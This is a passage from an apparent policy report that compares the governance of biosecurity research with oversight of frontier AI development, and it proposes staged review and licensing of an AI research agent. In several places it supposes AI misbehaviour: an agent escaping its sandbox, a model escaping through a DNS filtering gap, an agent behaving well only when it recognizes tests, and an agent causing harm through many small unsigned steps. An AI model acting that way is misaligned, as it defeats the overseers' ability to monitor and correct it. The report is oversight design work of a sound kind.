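According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. No outside body could penalize Microsoft, because the two companies had created the safety board by private agreement. There is no public evidence that the test harmed anyone, but Microsoft, which had a product to launch, was able to proceed without going through the safety board that was supposed to check it.

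#### Missing safety reports

At the White House in July 2023, leading developers including Google and OpenAI promised to publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group that included xAI promised to be open about how they managed severe risks. Three releases in 2025 tested these promises.

| Model | Released | Safety report | The developer's position |
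|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About three weeks later | The first version was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No separate report | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | About six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google and OpenAI relied on definitions, as Boston University had done. Google fairly argued that a preview is not a finished product, but the public could already use the model. OpenAI's claim was plausible because GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model. In both cases, though, the developer decided what its own promise covered. Unpublished tests may still have made Grok 4 safer, but customers could not judge those tests when the model came out.

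A missing report is much easier to discover than an unapproved test, because anyone can look for the report on release day. It can also be easier to punish. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it, so a developer might argue that a preview does not count as deployment.

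### The chance of escaping an audit

Suppose the central board audits the full quarter of negative attestations that the 2026 biology policy allows each year, choosing them at random, and every audit of a false statement exposes it. A scientist who files one false statement a year has a 75 percent chance of avoiding an audit in any one year. The chance of avoiding one for several years is:

chance of escape = (1 − share audited)ⁿ

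where n is the number of years. Over three years it is 0.75³, or 42 percent.

| Share audited each year | Escape for one year | Escape for three years | Escape for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 24% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |

The policy sets a maximum but no minimum, so 42 percent is the lowest three-year chance of escape it allows under these assumptions. Audits will also miss some false statements, since a carefully worded proposal can mislead an auditor as well as a funder. If audits exposed only half of them, the three-year chance of escape would rise to about 67 percent.

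The threat of losing federal funding for five years might still deter a scientist who expects to apply for grants throughout a career. It is less likely to deter someone planning a single dangerous experiment, who has at least a 75 percent chance of avoiding the audit.

### Why more stages do not catch undeclared work

Reviewing a project several times seems to protect much better than reviewing it once. If three stages of review each miss 30 percent of dangerous projects, and their errors are independent, only 2.7 percent (0.3³) of those projects will get past all three.

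But that calculation assumes that every project reaches the reviewers. Suppose scientists never declare 20 percent of dangerous projects, and every stage examines only declared ones. Out of 1,000 dangerous projects, the reviewers would never see 200. They would miss about 22 of the other 800, for a total of 222:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.027 ≈ 0.22

The total missed is therefore about 22 percent, eight times the first estimate. The figures are invented, but they show which improvements would help most.

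| Change to the system | Dangerous projects missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 222 |
| Add a fourth stage that also misses 30% | 206 |
| Halve the share that each of the three stages misses | 203 |
| Audit a quarter of undeclared projects and catch all of those | 172 |
| Halve the share of undeclared projects | 124 |

Nobody knows how many dangerous projects scientists fail to declare. Gillum wrote in the fall of 2025 that some researchers were rewriting grant proposals in vague language to avoid review, but gave no figures. Others, like the Boston team, may sincerely believe that a rule does not apply to them. Clearer definitions would help these researchers declare more of their work, while audits are more useful against deliberate evasion. Neither would have reached the Reedley warehouse, whose operators had filed no attestation to audit.

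## Which institution should review AI work at each stage

Five kinds of reviewer could oversee AI work: the developer's own board, the project's funder, an independent assessor, a government regulator or an international body. The people who know most about a project usually want it to go ahead, while outsiders with nothing to gain from it have trouble finding out what it involves. An auditor can find undeclared work only if it has the right to look for it, and no American institution has that right over frontier AI as a whole.

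### Five possible reviewers

| Reviewer | Information | Independence | Power to stop work | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own board | Potentially everything, if staff pass it on | Low | Complete | Hours | The company's own projects, in any country |
| Funder or investor | Mostly what the company reports | Low for investors, moderate for public funders | Can refuse the next payment | Months | Only the work or companies it pays for |
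| Independent assessor | Deep, where the company allows it | Moderate, depending on who invites and pays | None | Days to notice a problem, weeks to publish | Companies that agree |
| Government regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | High toward companies, but open to political pressure | Strong, if a law grants it | Days to a year or more | Private work at home, and foreign models sold there |
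| International body | What governments and companies share | High toward companies, low toward its members | Usually none | Often years | Wide on paper, but countries can stay out |

Before a training run begins, only the developer's staff know the plan in detail. The board could ask to see it, but at OpenAI the veto over a run belongs to executives, and Anthropic's board normally learns of development decisions afterward. Directors who meet a few times a year are better placed to set the rules for approving runs and hear complaints about them than to approve each run.

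In biology, funders do much of the review at this stage. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) imagines the US National Science Foundation using its grants in a similar way for AI. Each university would set up a committee with at least two faculty members, an expert in ethics or policy, and two representatives of communities that the research might affect. The committee would review funded work on autonomous systems before anyone published it, licensed it or took it to a commercial partner. This might suit a robotics laboratory that depends on grants, but the review would come after the experiments and would not cover companies that pay for their own training.

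Private investors are poorly placed to review AI projects before they start. They usually buy a share in a company instead of funding a particular training run, so they have no proposal to refuse, and they profit if the product sells. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, shared a safety board with the company but tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval.

Speed matters more once training starts. The developer can halt a training job within minutes, though OpenAI's staff took hours to decide to halt one in September 2026. A regulator waiting for an incident report would have acted even later. An embedded assessor could see a warning the same day as the staff, but cannot order anyone to stop.

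Outside reviewers are most useful when a model is about to be deployed, whether to staff or to the public. At that stage they can test the model itself instead of relying on a forecast, and executives are under the most pressure to approve it. A regulator could refuse permission, which an assessor cannot do. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that a government can act quickly but may give little explanation.

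Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Still, a state can't send inspectors into foreign laboratories.

An international body might be able to review AI work if governments gave it access. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors who could have caught the Soviet Union's secret weapons program. For now, an international body could more realistically circulate test results and incident reports, though this would also require governments to cooperate. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute could lose access to some of the models it most needs to test.

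### What carries over from biology

In both fields, the people who want to do the work usually decide first whether the rules apply to it, as Boston University did with its hybrid coronavirus and OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

Vague categories make these decisions easier to defend. Grinbaum and Adomaitis complain that, under American biosecurity guidelines, scientists were supposed to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They think this language suits lawyers better than working biologists. AI companies have set themselves equally vague conditions, such as OpenAI's promise to hold back a training run until it had "more evidence of alignment".

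The conflicts of interest found in oversight of biological research also arise in AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to hazardous biological data, criticizes letting a research funder run oversight and delegate it to the institutions it funds. It calls for an arbiter "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons". An AI company's safety committee does not meet this standard. An embedded assessor comes closer, but still needs the company's permission to stay. The proposal also notes that scientists find it hard to appeal the decisions of many review boards, so independence alone does not make a reviewer fair.

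### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is who funds the research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to apply dual-use review to AI, but accept that it can't be enforced in the usual way, through funding, because private companies pay for most of the work. Enforcement has to rely instead on a law, a condition of sale, or access to something else a developer needs, such as computer chips.

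An AI regulator would have few developers to watch. The Federal Select Agent Program oversees about 230 institutions, but only twelve companies had published frontier AI safety frameworks by December 2025. A regulator could visit each company monthly with 144 inspections a year, fewer than the program made in 2024. Each visit would take more expertise, but the largest training runs are harder to hide than a laboratory in a warehouse because they need huge computing sites that draw a great deal of electricity.

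In 2023, Grinbaum and Adomaitis expected AI to be harder to supervise than nuclear energy because nuclear work needs rare materials that international bodies monitor, while small teams could already build useful language models cheaply. They were right about small models and adapting existing ones, but few companies can afford to train the most capable model of the day. Supervision is therefore easiest while a model is new and gets much harder once other people have its weights.

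A laboratory that loses its select-agent registration must immediately stop using the agents, and inspectors can count the vials. Once someone has sent an AI model's file to computers in several countries, inspectors have no way to count the copies. Microbes also multiply, but they cannot be sent over the internet. Security during training is more important in AI because catching a thief may not recover every copy.

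Capabilities are also harder to predict in AI than in biology, though biologists have trouble with this too. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that for many decades regulators would be unable to judge a pathogen's danger with enough certainty from its genome alone, according to *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the Federal Select Agent Program's lessons for AI.

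The committee suggested keeping a database of worrying genetic sequences, each marked with a "yellow flag". Anderson-Samways and Acharya propose an AI version that would record training methods and early behavior associated with earlier dangerous models. A new run that shared those features would need extra precautions. This would help with familiar dangers, but a new training method could produce a dangerous ability without matching any entry in the database.

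#### Ninety days is a long time in AI

The central board for biology should normally give its advice within 90 days. That delay is tolerable for a flu experiment that might take several years, but in AI it is about as long as the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability to measure closed models' lead over open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

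The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. The closed model with the matching score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If a regulator had held Fable 5.1 for a 90-day review before its release, and Kimi's developer had kept to the same schedule, the downloadable model would have come out first:

64 − 90 = −26 days

The public would have waited until November 30 for the supervised model, 26 days after anyone could have downloaded a comparable one. With a 30-day review, the supervised model would have come out 34 days before the comparable one.

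This exaggerates the problem somewhat. Kimi's developer may have learned from closed models already on the market, in which case delaying those models would have slowed Kimi as well. The index also does not measure dangerous abilities separately, and the gap in those could be longer or shorter. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A reviewer could begin work while a model is still private instead of waiting for the company to announce a release date.

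### Four approaches and their critics

Grinbaum and Adomaitis want governments and companies to treat research on generative AI as dual-use research of concern, but not to prohibit it. They recommend using standard tests for deliberate misuse, having independent testers look for unintended harm, and publishing the results alongside the model. They would also divide responsibility among the developer, the companies that adapt a model and the people who use it, so that researchers are not held accountable for everything a system might do.

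They acknowledge that small research teams might struggle to comply, and that an international industry with low barriers to entry could leave the framework without "teeth". They also doubt that anyone can reliably weigh risks against benefits when a model has no single purpose. Their remaining argument is largely political: applying the label would show that society takes the technology seriously and would give scientists and politicians a common way to discuss it.

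There is some demand for such a framework. Chan and colleagues cite interviews with 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy organizations, 74 percent of whom wanted clearer standards for AI in biology. They recommend assessing AI-enabled biological research before it starts and throughout its life cycle. But neither clearer standards nor a label would give a reviewer the power to stop a private company.

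A licensing system could fill that gap. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider the select-agent rules a good precedent for AI because they cover research as well as finished products, regardless of who funds the work. They report that the select-agent program suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered.

Those ten cases show that the program punished violations, but not how many accidents it prevented. Its record on restricted experiments is better evidence, and suggests that reviewers were willing to refuse experiments. Between 2014 and 2021, laboratories asked about 113 experiments. Twenty met the definition of a restricted experiment, and the program refused eight of them (40 percent) because they could have made a disease harder to control.

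The three former CDC officials whom Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed all thought registration worked, but two of them had been inspectors for the program. The third, who by then helped run a high-containment laboratory, said one of the lab's researchers faced a year's wait to register. A wait that long would be about four times the December gap between Kimi and the closed models.

The study argues for Canada's system, which keeps a list but also requires laboratories to assess the risks of newly engineered organisms to get a license. For AI, it recommends combining checklists for known dangers with case-by-case judgment. It also recommends licensing only the riskiest development, because broader licensing could strengthen the largest companies' hold on the market. It argues that governments probably can't hire enough AI experts, who earn far more in industry than most regulators do.

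Gillum objects to systems that concentrate on approving proposals, because risks can appear later in routine work. Gillum wants reviewers to return during the research and before publication, and proposes a national biosafety agency that would support scientists more than police them. The agency would run an anonymous system for reporting accidents and near misses, modeled on those in aviation and other risky industries. These proposals concern how a central agency should work and are compatible with a strong one.

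In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former FBI agent replying to Gillum supported the reforms but warned that growing political conflict over biosecurity could undermine any new framework before it was established. An AI regulator would face the same danger, especially after the dispute over Anthropic's models.

Learning from incidents works best when they are frequent and small. AI companies had several incidents in 2026 that their competitors might have learned from, but a shared reporting system would be hard to keep anonymous in an industry with so few leading developers. Anyone who read about a model escaping through a gap in DNS filtering could probably guess the company. Legal protection for those who report problems promptly might work better than anonymity. Neither would help if the first serious incident were also catastrophic,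 so somebody has to decide in advance what to do about that case.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that controlling models can be the main defense. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of protection against AI risks and say it must become central. They criticize people who rely mainly on slowing AI progress, but accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time.

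Supporters of licensing can answer that better defenses will not stop a model from sabotaging the company that is training it. Those defenses also take time to build, because hospitals have to repair their software and companies that sell synthetic DNA have to improve their screening. A licensing requirement that delays a dangerous release gives them more time.

Kapoor and colleagues could reply that the delay helps only if somebody uses it to work on defenses. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how long control of the frontier lasts. If open-weight models stay about three months behind, control provides only that much delay each time, and a government that did nothing with it would gain very little. If the gap grew to several years, licensing would be much more useful.

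### One project from plan to release

Suppose an American company plans to train an agent that does AI research. The agent will propose experiments, write the code and train small models to test its ideas. Training the agent will use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and last four months. The company wants to use the agent internally first and sell access to it later.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recommends that machines that can do science have a safety case, independent evaluation, limited permissions and continuous monitoring. People should be able to suspend them immediately, and should give them more autonomy only after they have proved reliable. The design below divides these jobs among the institutions and assumes that Congress has passed a licensing law.

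| Stage | Who reviews | Main evidence | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Company leaders, an embedded assessor and the regulator | Safety case, a dissenting report and results from earlier agents | Any of the leaders, or the regulator within 30 days |
| Training | Company monitors and the assessor | Monitoring records and secret tests at five checkpoints | The company at once, or the regulator on the assessor's advice |
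| Internal deployment | The same people, with reports to the company's board | Records of the agent's actions and the pace of the company's research | The company, its board or the regulator |
| Release | The regulator and a government testing institute | Tests with the safeguards on and off | The regulator, subject to appeal |

Investors have no vote in this design, though they could make payments depend on the company keeping its license.

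#### The plan

The company already has a license covering its computing sites, its security and the staff who can access the model weights, so the reviewers need to examine only what is new about this run. The assessor writes the dissenting report so that no employee has to argue against a project their managers want.

Training may begin if the regulator does not object within 30 days. The total computing power triggers the review, so the company cannot avoid it by splitting the run or calling the agent a programming assistant.

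Even an honest plan can be wrong. For example, the safety case might assume that the agent will be too weak to escape its sandbox, and all three reviewers might accept this because earlier agents were too weak. To guard against that, the assessor should use the strongest existing model to try to break the sandbox before training begins.

#### Training

The assessor tests the agent at five points during the training run. Anderson-Samways and Acharya warn that developers can train a model to do well on published tests, so the regulator keeps its tests secret and changes them often. If a result looks dangerous, the company stops training for three days while people investigate.

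Some alarms will be false. Suppose each test has a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one needless stop is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

The run will have an average of half a false alarm, so three-day stops would delay the four-month project by an average of 1.5 days. If every alarm instead led to a 90-day review, the average delay would be 45 days, and the company would have a strong motive to argue that nothing was wrong. Short stops are easier to accept, but three days may be too few to understand a strange result, and the regulator would then have to decide on weak evidence whether to extend the stop.

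The company must also immediately report any unauthorized entry into an outside system, even if it does no damage. An agent that recognizes tests could still behave well at all five checkpoints, so the assessor also reads samples of the agent's ordinary work and can talk to any employee without asking the company first.

#### Internal deployment

For this project, the move into staff use may be the most dangerous step, because the agent will start helping to build its successor.

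Experts disagree about how much such an agent could do. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether frontier agents can carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Yet METR concluded that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. These findings can both be true because an agent may be poor at choosing a research question but excellent at running experiments that somebody else has chosen. The reviewers should therefore measure how quickly the company's research is moving rather than wait for the agent to write a good paper.

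At first, staff run every experiment the agent proposes. Later, the agent may run small ones alone. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests requiring explicit, recorded human authorization for any irreversible intervention or the release of a self-modifying agent. Here, the agent needs a person's signature before it changes its own weights or trains a successor. If the successor's training would exceed the computing threshold, the company must submit a new plan.

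Too many requests would tire employees, who would soon sign by habit without checking. If copies of the agent asked permission 2,000 times a day and each request took three minutes to check, the company would need 100 hours of staff time every day. Requiring signatures only for a few serious actions keeps the number manageable, but an agent could then do harm through many small steps that need no signature.

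Reporting at fixed intervals can also mislead reviewers. If the agent doubles the pace of research, a report every three months covers as much progress as one every six months did before. Reports should be due after a set amount of progress or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

#### Release

The regulator and the testing institute begin their work while the company's staff are using the agent, so the final decision need not add much delay. They attack the version that customers will get, then test the agent without its safeguards to see what a thief could do with it. The company publishes the results on release day, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If the regulator refuses permission, it must explain why in writing, and the company can appeal.

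The institute also shares its findings with similar bodies abroad, which saves them from repeating every test and may alert them to the same ability in other models. It warns the maintainers of important software before the release. If the agent can find unknown flaws, the maintainers may have only about three months to fix them before a comparable open-weight model appears.

None of this would stop a foreign company from training a similar agent and keeping it for its own staff. The American regulator could bar the company from selling the agent in the United States, but the company might not want to sell it there. The regulator would need the foreign government's consent to inspect the company's computers, and that government would probably demand the right to inspect American ones in return.
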